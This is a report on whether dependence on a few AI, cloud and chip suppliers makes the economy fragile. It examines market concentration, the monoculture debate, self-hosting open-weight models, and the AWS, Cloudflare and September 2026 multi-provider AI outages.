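# Does dependence on a few AI providers make the economy fragile, and does running models locally help?

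## How AI services are supplied, and when dependence becomes systemic

Dependence on AI providers means that many organisations rely on a few companies that offer AI models as a service over the internet. For example, an insurer's claims software or a hospital's note-taking program sends text to a provider's computers and receives an answer a few seconds later. Providers rent much of their computing from a handful of cloud companies, which buy most of their chips from even fewer designers and factories. Concentration, the economists' term for the degree to which many users depend on few suppliers, can arise at any point in this chain.

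Regulators and security researchers worry that concentration makes an economy fragile, since one fault could stop work in thousands of organisations at once. Some users try to protect themselves by self-hosting, which means running a model on machines they control instead of using a provider's service. They download an open-weight model, one whose learned parameters (its "weights") the developer has published. Users can't self-host a closed model, because its weights stay with the developer or with hosts the developer approves. How much self-hosting protects users depends on which parts of the supply chain they still share with everyone else.

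### The layers of supply

AI reaches an office through four layers. Chips do the arithmetic. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent out their use. Model developers use those chips to train models and run them for customers. Applications, such as a coding assistant or a tool that searches contracts, let staff use a model without knowing which one it is.

Concentration is highest in chips. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD's competition committee, puts Nvidia's share of graphics processors for AI at over 80%. Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of contract production of the most advanced chips, and its leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, relied on its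 technology. TSMC needs machines from the Dutch firm ASML to print the finest circuits, and no other company sells an equivalent. SK Hynix of South Korea has more than half the market in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors.

Rival chip designs only partly spread this risk. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks who owns AI hardware, estimates that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in chips it designed itself. Trouble at Nvidia would therefore hurt Google less than its competitors. But if TSMC's figure is right, almost every alternative to Nvidia also depends on TSMC.

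Amazon took 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to figures from the market analysts Synergy Research Group reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their joint share of 61% has hardly changed in years. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 63% a year earlier, and at 62% and 61% in the two years before that. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated and has become more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

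Figures for the model layer are less reliable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an investor's estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the enterprise market for language models in late 2025, counting access through an API, the interface that a customer's software uses to call a model. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, says market-share data are difficult to obtain and counts suppliers instead. The number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number of developers offering the best model available at some price rose from 2 to 8 over three years, and a developer usually kept that position for only a few months.

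Customers can choose from many capable models, even though most of their spending goes to three firms. These alternatives help a lot when a customer loses a provider permanently and has a month to find another. They help much less if the provider fails suddenly during the workday and the customer has never tried a different model.

The OECD brief gives no market shares for applications, but it lists hazards such as lock-in, exclusive partnerships and bundling with software the customer already has.

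The table uses the shares above to compare the layers on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, count a market as very concentrated above 2,500. Where a source gives only a minimum or a joint share, the table shows the lowest score consistent with it. For example, three firms with 88% between them score lowest when their shares are equal, which gives 3 × 29.3², or about 2,580.

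| Layer | Largest suppliers | Date | Index | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors for AI | Nvidia, over 80% | 2025 | over 6,400 | Jackson and Hogg |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, about 90% | 2024 | about 8,100 | Jackson and Hogg |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, over 50% | 2025 | over 2,500 | Jackson and Hogg |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | Q3 2026 | about 1,350 | Haranas |
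| Enterprise access to language models | three companies, 88% together | late 2025 | at least 2,580 | *Reframing AI Loss of Control* |

The cloud ranks as the least concentrated layer of the supply chain, though competition authorities have studied it far more than the other layers. These comparisons are rough because, as Jackson and Hogg point out, the OECD has not formally defined the markets. They also note that high concentration is not necessarily a problem, since firms may have earned it by spending heavily on research.

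Market shares also don't show how quickly a failure would affect users. If TSMC's factories stopped tomorrow, every chip already in a data centre would keep working and the shortage would be felt over months, whereas customers notice within a minute if a provider's login system breaks. The highest shares in the table are therefore in the layers where a failure would take longest to reach users, and the scores understate how much the cloud and model layers matter for sudden failures.

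Some companies also operate at more than one layer. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and develops the Gemini models. Amazon invested a further $4 billion in the model developer Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud as its primary partner for training. Anthropic has since started selling cloud services itself, with 2% of the market in Haranas's figures. So applications from different vendors may use the same model, and competing models may run in the same company's data centres. A firm that counts its suppliers at only one layer can easily overestimate how many of them are independent.

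### Four ways to run a model

An organisation can use a large model in four main ways. It can use a closed model as a service, buy access to an open-weight model run by another company (a host), install an open-weight model on machines rented from a cloud company, or install one on hardware it owns. These arrangements differ in who can stop the service and who can alter the model.

| Arrangement | Who can switch it off | Who can change the model |
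|---|---|---|
| Closed model as a service | The provider, or the cloud company that the provider uses | The provider |
| Open-weight model from a host | The host, or the host's cloud company | The host, on its own service |
| Open-weight model on rented cloud machines | The cloud company, or the user | The user |
| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | The user | The user |

A government can order any company in the middle column to act if it has authority over that company. In the last arrangement, the government has to deal with the user directly.

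The provider of a closed model has almost complete control over it. The provider can retire a version, change the rules on acceptable use, close an account or train the model to answer differently, and the customer has no copy to fall back on. Some of these changes come from a change of leadership, a dispute or a government's demand rather than from engineering, and are called provider governance instability here. Changes to a model can also do damage without an outage. A new version that is better for most customers may break a process that one firm has carefully tested, and the firm may not find out for weeks.

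A host of an open-weight model has the same powers over its own service, but the customer can take the same weights to another host or run them itself. The developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, though it can decline to publish the next version. For similar reasons, the OECD brief says open models reduce dependence on a limited number of providers, but it warns that common standards can also build up one company's ecosystem.

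A user who runs an open-weight model on rented cloud machines controls the model, but the cloud company still controls the electricity, the network and the chips. An outage at the cloud company stops an open-weight model just as it stops a closed one. Users can avoid this only by running the model on their own hardware, and they are then responsible for spare parts, cooling, staff who can repair the system at night, and the software that loads and runs the model, which usually comes from outside. Owning machines is still common for computing in general. The research firm Omdia put cloud and on-premises systems at 36% of all workloads each in 2025, according to TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*. That figure covers every kind of software, however, and AI models need scarcer and more expensive machines than most.

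### One firm's risk and everyone's

A firm choosing among these arrangements will consider how often each one fails. For the economy as a whole, the number of firms disrupted at the same time also matters. Systemic fragility is the chance that one fault harms many organisations at once, causing a larger total loss than if they had been harmed at separate times.

Suppose that 100 firms each run their own AI system, and that each system fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. Over a year, that adds up to 100 × 365 × 0.01 = 365 firm-days of failure, or an average of one firm down per day. No firms would be down on 37% of days, and ten or more would be down on the same day about once every 36,000 years.

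If all 100 firms instead use one provider, which runs its machines better than they could and fails on only 0.2% of days, the loss drops to 73 firm-days a year, a fifth of what it was. But all 100 firms are then down on the same day, roughly once every sixteen months.

When firms share a provider, their average loss falls but the worst day gets worse. Each firm still has good reason to share, because its own days of failure fall from 3.65 a year to 0.73 and it does not bear the extra harm that a general failure does to everyone else. Concentration therefore turns sensible individual decisions into a collective vulnerability, as *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues about financial firms in the United Kingdom.

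Whether sharing a system leaves the economy worse off depends on how much simultaneous failures cost. If 100 firms down together cost exactly 100 times as much as one firm down alone, sharing is better, because it loses 73 firm-days a year instead of 365, and the worst day needs no special attention. Sharing becomes worse if a firm-day lost in a general outage costs more than five times as much as one lost in isolation (365 divided by 73). If damage grew with the square of the number of firms down, the separate systems would cause about 726 units of damage a year and the shared one 7,300.

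For much office work, the multiplier is probably close to one. A day without help drafting marketing copy costs a firm about the same whether or not its competitors have also lost theirs, and staff can catch up the next day. The multiplier rises when firms serve as substitutes for one another. Patients whose clinic cannot book them in will try another, but that doesn't help if the other clinic has the same fault. The multiplier also rises when firms supply each other, so that a halt at one leaves others idle, and when everyone needs the same spare capacity or repair engineers at once. A shared fault would be especially harmful in payments, ambulance dispatch and power grid control, because the work cannot wait and the usual substitute may be down as well.

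*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) draws on research into banking crises, nuclear safety and complex systems to propose criteria for distinguishing systemic risk from ordinary risk. The criteria are the scale of the damage, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether the harm might be irreversible, and whether connections between the parts let a failure spread in ways that are hard to predict. The collective-harm criterion describes what the multiplier measures in the 100-firm example. That example doesn't include the spread of failure from firm to firm. Its 100 firms all fail directly because they share a component, which engineers call a common-cause failure, whereas a bank run passes from one bank to the next. A real outage can involve both if the firms that stop first then cause their customers to stop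 too.

The example makes three further simplifications. It assumes that firms with their own systems fail independently, which isn't true if they all install the same faulty update. It also assumes that no firm has a backup. Switching work to a second system when the main one fails, known as failover, can reduce losses under either arrangement if the backup does not fail for the same reason. Finally, the example assumes that a failed system stops responding, but a model that many firms share may instead keep responding and make the same errors for all of them.

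### The monoculture argument

Security researchers had this dispute about operating systems two decades ago. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cited IDC's figure that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and compared this to a crop monoculture, which can be lost entirely to one blight. Computers that run the same code have the same flaws, so a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can use the same attack on almost all of them.

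The most useful part of their argument for AI is the distinction between redundancy and diversity. Redundancy means having spare copies, which protects well against random faults such as a dead disk, but hardly at all against a flaw that every copy contains. Protecting against a shared flaw requires diversity, which means using systems of different kinds. A provider with ten data centres has redundancy, so a fire in one of them need not interrupt service. But a bad update that goes out to all ten will affect every customer, and so will a decision to withdraw the model.

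Hacker and colleagues argue that when hundreds of applications depend on one model, they form a monoculture in which a single failure can disrupt all of them at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* compares a market with few suppliers to a country that relies on one crop, and warns that a single failure could grow into a global outage.

The comparison with Windows understates how quickly a fault in a hosted model can reach customers and overstates how hard it is to repair. A worm had to spread between computers, and any firewall on the way might have stopped it. Customers of a hosted model all call the same service, so a fault there reaches them all at once. But they also all recover once the provider fixes the service, whereas in 2003 the owners of millions of computers each had to install a patch.

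Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, later qualified it heavily. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he observed that the Storm worm had infected only between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because machines with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, patches and settings. Diversity is also expensive, he argued, because a company that runs two systems needs expertise in both, and a single system run by experts is much safer than two run by administrators who know neither well. A second system also adds little protection, since the diversity that protects potatoes in South America comes from hundreds of varieties. It may even reduce security, because an attacker can enter through the weaker of the two. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) went further and defended monoculture, provided it is combined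 with automated diversity, in which software varies the copies of a program so that the same attack does not work on all of them.

How far these objections apply to AI depends on the type of failure. Schneier's point about the weaker entrance concerns intruders, who need only one way in. A second working supplier protects a firm against outages, because the firm stops only when both suppliers are down. The point about expertise applies fully to AI. Expertise is why the provider in the 100-firm example fails on 0.2% of days while the firms' own systems fail on 1%, and a firm that brings a model in-house should expect to lose some of that reliability.

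In 2020, Geer, Jardine and Leverett treated the risk from attacks as the product of how likely an attack is, how likely it is to succeed, and how much harm it does. Attacks on large providers are often less likely to succeed, because these providers employ specialists and see attacks on many customers. But large providers also attract more attackers, and a successful attack on one harms more people.

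A provider with better security than a small firm can still be more likely to suffer a breach if it is attacked far more often. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A small firm that faces ten attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, has an 18% yearly risk of a breach. A provider that is twenty times harder to breach, at 0.1% per attempt, but faces a thousand attempts a year has a 63% risk. These numbers are invented and real ones are scarce, so the calculation does not establish which is safer in practice.

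In 2005, Geer's *monoculture on the back of the envelope* applied the same formula to an office with 5,000 identical computers, assuming that an infection of one would spread to all. If each user had just a 1 in 7,200 chance of infection, the office was more likely than not to lose every computer. Geer thought the only consistent policies were to embrace monoculture, because identical machines can be managed the same way, or to avoid it for the sake of survival.

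Self-hosting does not automatically amount to the second policy. A firm that installs an open-weight model on its own machines no longer goes down when a provider does. But if thousands of firms download the same popular weights and run them with the same software, their systems again share the same flaws, and each firm has to find and install the repair itself.

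## The Amazon cloud failure of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, a fault in one database service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted banks, games, restaurants and AI services for most of a working day. The fault began in US-East-1, AWS's oldest and largest region, in northern Virginia. A cloud region is a cluster of closely connected data centres. AWS divides each region into availability zones, so that if one zone has a fire or power cut, the others can keep running.

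### The missing address

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to DNS, the system that turns a name into a machine's numerical address. The missing entry belonged to DynamoDB, a database that AWS rents to customers and also uses in many of its own services. DynamoDB runs on so many machines that software has to keep its DNS records current. A program called the Planner regularly lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently in three zones and write the newest list to DNS.

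That night, one Enactor ran into unusual delays and was still working through an old list when a second Enactor finished writing a much newer one. An Enactor checks only once, before it starts, that its list is newer than the last. The slow Enactor was relying on a check that was now out of date, so it wrote its old list over the new one. The second Enactor then ran a routine clean-up of very old lists and deleted the one now in use. This emptied DynamoDB's entry for the region at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. The deletion left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

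Engineers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which process finishes first. AWS ran three Enactors for redundancy, and if one had crashed, the others would have carried on. But this fault came from two of them interacting, so a single Enactor could not have caused it.

Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Customers could connect to the database again by 2:40.

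### Why the disruption lasted another twelve hours

The DynamoDB outage also affected EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software keeps a lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to confirm it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually lapsed. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

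When the database came back, the software tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. The renewals took so long that they expired before finishing and went back into the queue, until the software was making no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the management machines, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again.

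The network software then developed a backlog too, and many new virtual machines started without a working connection. As a result, the load balancers, which spread requests across machines and test whether each one is healthy, repeatedly took machines out of service and put them back. The extra load slowed the tests, which triggered an automatic failover that also removed working capacity. Engineers turned that failover off at 9:36 a.m. AWS lifted its last limits on new virtual machines at 1:50 p.m. and had most services back to normal by 2:20, although some customers' data warehouses stayed down until early the next morning.

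### Who lost service

The AI search engine Perplexity reported errors six minutes after the database entry vanished and was down for about three hours, according to the copy of its status log in Pingoru's *Perplexity incident* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reported that users also lost access to ChatGPT and Amazon's assistant Alexa+. ChatGPT's trouble seems to have been mainly with logins. IsDown's *Single Sign On (SSO) login issues* (2025), a copy of OpenAI's status entry, describes about two hours of problems logging in and receiving one-time codes by text message.

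Claude's website also went down for a few minutes on 20 October, while AWS was still recovering. But Anthropic's *Claude.ai is unavailable* (2025) attributes this to the company's own faulty software deployment, so a list of every service that failed that day would overstate the effects of the Amazon fault.

Outside AI, the payment app Venmo and the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood reported disruption (Michigan Public, 2025). Some callers to companies that ran their call centres on AWS heard busy tones or silence. The broadest measurement comes from Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud downtime and monitors more than 7,000 online services. Its *AWS us-east-1 Outage* found disruption at roughly 30% of them, almost double the share in a Google Cloud failure four months earlier.

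Many of those affected were far from Virginia. In Britain, users reported problems at Lloyds, Bank of Scotland and the tax authority, according to Storyboard18's *As global AWS outage disrupted major platforms*. One reason is that AWS runs some worldwide functions from US-East-1, including changes to access permissions, as Sayer reported in Network World. During the first hour and a half, some customers could not sign in to AWS's control panel for other regions. Some users of Redshift, its data warehouse, could not run queries in any region, because a defect made the software look up their user groups in Virginia. A company that keeps all its own systems in London can also have to stop work when US-East-1 fails, if a supplier's software runs there.

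Until 2:40 a.m., customers could not open support cases. AWS's support site had switched to another region as planned, but a program that supplies account details began returning invalid responses, which locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to bypass that program if it failed to respond, but not if its responses were invalid.

### What the failure cost

Parametrix put the financial loss to US companies at $500 million to $650 million. CyberCube, which builds risk models for insurers, estimated only the losses that insurers would have to pay, and put these at $38 million to $581 million worldwide. It used a model of which organisations depend on each cloud, and counted nearly 70,000 as probably affected. CyberCube thought the lower end of its range more likely because the outage was short, AWS might compensate customers, and many firms might not claim.

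Insured losses from the outage are a poor guide to total losses. Most cyber policies pay only after a waiting period of 8 to 12 hours, according to Parametrix. Moody's analysed more than 570 service providers and found that 59% were working again within 8 hours and 79% within 12 (cited in Zywave, 2025). Many firms therefore recovered before their insurance would have started to cover them.

Parametrix's figure leaves out companies outside the United States, and neither estimate covers the time that individuals lost. Parametrix told the insurance news site Artemis two days after the failure that worldwide losses might reach billions. But Moody's warned that downtime does not necessarily mean lost revenue. A shop that is offline for three hours at night, for example, may make the same sales the next morning. Parametrix also has a commercial interest in large estimates, because it sells policies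 that pay out automatically after such outages.

Even the higher figures are modest for an event this widespread. A $650 million loss shared among 70,000 organisations would average about $9,300 each, though the two numbers come from different groups of firms. By comparison, one ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar in 2025 cost an estimated £1.9 billion. The Amazon failure also cost far less than the extreme cloud outage that the insurance market Lloyd's modelled in 2017, which Actuarial Review puts at $15 billion to $121 billion.

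The timing probably limited the damage, because the most severe phase fell overnight in the United States. Parametrix found that transport, trading and logistics firms suffered most in the morning, when they needed extra machines and could not start them. None of the estimates compares the loss with what the same hours of downtime would have cost if they had occurred at separate times, so they can't show whether the damage was systemic.

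### Cloudflare, a supplier that users never chose

Four weeks later, an outage at Cloudflare made ChatGPT and other AI services unreachable, though most of their users have no contract with Cloudflare. The company routes traffic between websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and speeding up delivery. It handles roughly 20% of internet traffic, according to ThaiCERT's *Cloudflare Outage Causes Global Internet Disruption* (2025).

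According to the company's own account in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database, which caused a query to return duplicate rows. The query feeds a file of traits that Cloudflare's software uses to distinguish automated visitors from people. The software had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60, and it crashed when the duplicates pushed the file over the limit. Cloudflare sends this file to its whole network every few minutes to respond to new attacks, so the bad version spread quickly. Errors began at about 11:20 UTC. Engineers first suspected an attack, and most traffic did not flow normally until 14:30.

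Customers still on an older version of Cloudflare's software fared better. Their sites stayed up, but the software scored every visitor as a bot, so only sites that had chosen to block bots turned people away. Having two versions in use happened to limit the outage, but Cloudflare was already moving customers to the new one. Most customers also could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel, because its login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had failed.

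An AI provider's models can keep running during such an outage while nobody can reach them. A business that pays for two AI providers on different clouds may still lose access to both if they rely on the same company to handle incoming traffic and that company fails. Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) included advice to use more than one DNS supplier and to keep checking for reliance on a single vendor.

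### Do clouds fail less often than server rooms?

A company that leaves the cloud has to accept failures of its own machines. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, argues that running an application in several regions of one cloud gives it availability that most traditional data centres can't come close to, at a reasonable extra cost.

*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports a survey of data centre operators by the Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres. Half of the operators had had an outage with some impact in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. About one in ten of those outages was serious or severe. Power failures caused 45% of the most recent ones, and 57% of respondents said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000. If outages occur at random, these answers imply that a typical operator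 has one roughly every four years.

Uptime Institute's *Comparative availabilities of resilient cloud architectures* used status updates from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and found that most cloud zones and regions were available at least 99.99% of the time in 2022, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. More recent data show the same trade-off as the 100-firm example, with less downtime on average but more damaging extremes. Parametrix's *Critical Cloud Outage Events Down in 2025, But Outage Risk Remains Significant* (2026) puts critical cloud downtime at 175 hours in 2025, down 28% from 2024, but the October failure was the largest event the company had ever recorded.

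These figures aren't directly comparable. The survey measures how many operators had at least one outage, whereas the cloud data measure minutes of downtime at each location. Counting incidents would make the cloud look worse. Forrester's *The AWS US-East Outage* called the October failure the region's fourth in five years, or nearly one a year, compared with one every four years for the surveyed operators. But a regional outage often leaves many customers unaffected, and US-East-1 is only one region. The survey also covered people who run data centres professionally, and a small firm's own servers may be much less reliable without anybody recording their outages.

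Another Uptime survey, taken in early 2026, offers a closer comparison. No more than 10% of respondents named an outside service, such as a public cloud, as the most common cause of their IT outages, while 23% named networks and 21% named power. Yet outside facilities, including rented data centre space, now hold 46% of company workloads, according to Uptime figures that Dubie reported in Network World. This is weak evidence in the cloud's favour because a network failure can also cut off a cloud service, and these respondents may run more of their own systems than most firms do.

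An average cloud region is probably more reliable, then, than an average server room, though nobody has shown by how much. But an AI provider can have faults of its own, even when it rents from a very reliable cloud. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* summarises an analysis of user complaints about four AI apps. The analysis counted a day as disrupted when an app drew more than ten times its usual number of reports, and found 51 such days in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 6 a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, which the analysis attributed to rapid growth.

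### What would have prevented the losses

The table compares four protections against the two failures. Its cost figures come from *When high availability hurts sustainability* (Rogers, 2025) and *Public Cloud Costs Versus Resiliency* (Rogers). The costs are relative to that of an application that runs in one place with no backup.

| Protection | Amazon, October | Cloudflare, November | Extra cost |
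|---|---|---|---|
| Second zone in the same region | Very little | No | 14% to 45% |
| Second region of the same cloud | Most of it, if set up in advance | No | About 50% for a standby, over 100% for two full copies |
| Second cloud | Yes | Only if its traffic avoids Cloudflare | Well above a second region |
| Own hardware | Yes, for whatever runs on it | Yes, for users inside the organisation | Machines, backup power, staff |

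A second zone would have helped little because the missing address served the entire region. Customers who kept a live copy of their DynamoDB data in another region could still read and write to that copy, although it fell out of sync with the data in Virginia. But anyone who needed to change access permissions while switching regions might have been unable to do so, since AWS handles those changes in US-East-1.

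A second region can be hard for one firm to justify. Using 2024 data, Rogers estimated that an application with a standby in another zone of the same region is down for an average of 2.9 hours a year, compared with 2.6 hours for one with a standby in another region. For an application that costs $100,000 a year to run, the standby in another region costs $36,000 more and saves 18 minutes of downtime, which works out to $120,000 per hour saved. In the worst-performing regions it saves 5.5 hours, at about $6,500 per hour. A payments company might pay that, but a firm that uses AI to draft brochures would not. AWS would earn more if customers used a second region, yet its *Multi-Region fundamental 1* advises that for most workloads it may be better to wait for AWS to repair the first. Firms that follow this advice are choosing sensibly, but when a region fails, all of those that rely on it will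 be waiting at the same time.

A second region also doesn't help when the fault is in software that every region shares. Google and Microsoft both had failures across many regions in 2025, and Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) concludes that even customers who had planned to switch regions probably went down. Using a second cloud provider protects against such failures. Uptime Institute estimated from its 2022 data that using two clouds might give 99.9995% availability, or about three minutes of downtime a year, but found that in the worst case two clouds did only marginally better than two regions.

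Customers of an AI service can't arrange any of this for the provider. Perplexity's users, for example, could not move the service to Oregon. They could only have switched to another service, ideally one on a different cloud, or run a model themselves.

Self-hosting a model would have helped in October, even on rented hardware. Virtual machines that were already running stayed up, so an open-weight model on a rented AWS machine could have kept running as long as it didn't need DynamoDB, a load balancer or extra capacity. A power cut at the data centre would have stopped it. A model on the organisation's own hardware would have avoided both the AWS failure and such a power cut, provided that the login system and the documents it searched were local too. Equipment on the premises may still depend on the cloud. The October failure also affected some management functions of Outposts, which are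 racks that AWS installs in customers' buildings.

Organisations that run their own hardware need a second site too. In September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire as workers removed it from a South Korean government data centre. According to Donnellan and colleagues, the fire disrupted hundreds of systems, including emergency services, and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of government data.

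## The day ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed together, September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within four hours. Outages at one AI service are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. Switching to a rival was harder than during the Amazon failure of October 2025, when people who had lost Perplexity could use a service such as Claude for most of the day. Paying for a second provider protects a firm against outages only if the two providers rarely fail together.

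### Timeline

The table uses Pacific time. Codex is OpenAI's coding tool, and Grok belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which many reports still call xAI.

| Service | Errors began | Main outage ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:07 a.m. | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
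| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m. | A routing error |

These times come from the companies' status pages and spokespeople, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. The reported times differ by a few minutes.

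Anthropic identified the cause of Claude's errors by 6:41, but the service did not start to recover until 8:25, according to the status log in Cornelißen's *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (2026). The errors affected seven Claude models, including older ones, so switching to an earlier version would often not have helped. OpenAI fixed its routing error after 34 minutes, but its status page recorded a second period of errors later. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* noted that Google's service history has no Gemini incident for that day.

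A firm that used Claude therefore lost both its main service and its backup for at least 34 minutes if the backup was ChatGPT, and for 2 hours and 46 minutes if it was Grok. In Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), the university's IT office logged problems with both OpenAI and Claude services that morning and did not declare the OpenAI problem over until 11:33.

### Three explanations

The large cloud providers apparently did not cause the outages. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally. The remaining explanations are a problem at a facility that some of the AI providers shared, a surge of users moving from one failed service to the next, and coincidence. More than one of these could be true.

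In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, partly to serve paying Claude subscribers, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, which Willison (2026) quotes. After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, as Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported.

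The timing also fits a shared fault. Claude began to fail seven minutes before Grok, but a gap that small may only reflect how quickly each company noticed. Anthropic told Gizmodo that the outage was partial, which is what would happen if a provider lost one of several sites and the others could not carry the whole load. Anthropic also buys capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could explain why Claude recovered 51 minutes before Grok.

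The two services may not have shared a building. Musk said SpaceXAI had moved its training to another site, Colossus 2, before it leased out Colossus 1, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. But the filing Willison quotes covers capacity at both sites, and two buildings can share a power supply or a network. A month before the outage, Fortune (2026) reported that gas turbines at Colossus had developed cracks, citing one person with knowledge of the site. SpaceXAI has not disclosed what went wrong on 3 September, so any connection with the turbines is a guess.

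Neither company has confirmed that the Memphis outage caused Claude to fail. Anthropic did not mention an outside supplier in its comments to WIRED, and there seems to be no later account that settles the question. Even if the Memphis outage did cause Claude's failure, it doesn't explain ChatGPT's, because none of the reports lists OpenAI as a SpaceX customer.

Some users suggested that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude. Something similar happened in June 2024, when Perplexity ran out of capacity during outages at ChatGPT and Claude. On its website, Perplexity blamed a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024).

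OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention a surge, but heavy traffic can make a routing error worse. In an earlier ChatGPT outage, according to OpenAI's write-up, a configuration change sent too much traffic to a small part of the available capacity and overloaded it. The same mistake would do more damage on a busy morning. However, OpenAI had fixed the main fault by 8:17, before Claude began to recover. If displaced users had been the main cause, ChatGPT should have kept struggling until they had somewhere else to go. The second period of errors means this explanation is still possible, but unlikely.

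Coincidence is more plausible than it first appears, because these services fail often. Rigsby reports in *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages* that ChatGPT had already had another disruption that Monday. If ChatGPT has one such incident a week at a random time, the chance that it starts during the 3 hours and 44 minutes when Claude or Grok was down is about 2%. The chance is about 7% if incidents happen only during a 50-hour working week, when traffic is heavy and engineers are making changes. These odds are low for any one morning, but a service that has dozens of bad days in a quarter has dozens of chances to overlap with another service's outage.

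ChatGPT and Claude were also down together on 20 April 2026, according to LADbible's *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (2026). A developer's post, which PulseAugur summarises, describes outages at all three services on 2 June, though this is weaker evidence. We can't tell from repeated overlaps which explanation is right, because a hidden shared supplier would also cause them.

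The Memphis outage most likely brought down Grok and part of Claude, while ChatGPT probably failed for its own reasons, perhaps with some extra load. The first claim is a fairly strong inference from the lease, the apology and the timing, but the second relies on OpenAI's word. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear cause, customers can't judge how likely such a failure is to happen again. A firm that chose Grok as its backup for Claude would have had to read SpaceX's filings to learn that one landlord might be able to cut off both services.

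### How often AI services fail

Ookla, the speed-testing company that runs Downdetector, a website where users report problems, counted 51 disruption days in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16 in the previous quarter. Claude had 39 of them, Gemini seven, Microsoft Copilot three and ChatGPT two. A date on which two apps had trouble counts twice. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Ookla examined 471 days of reports from the United States, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026, covering four AI apps and two cloud services.

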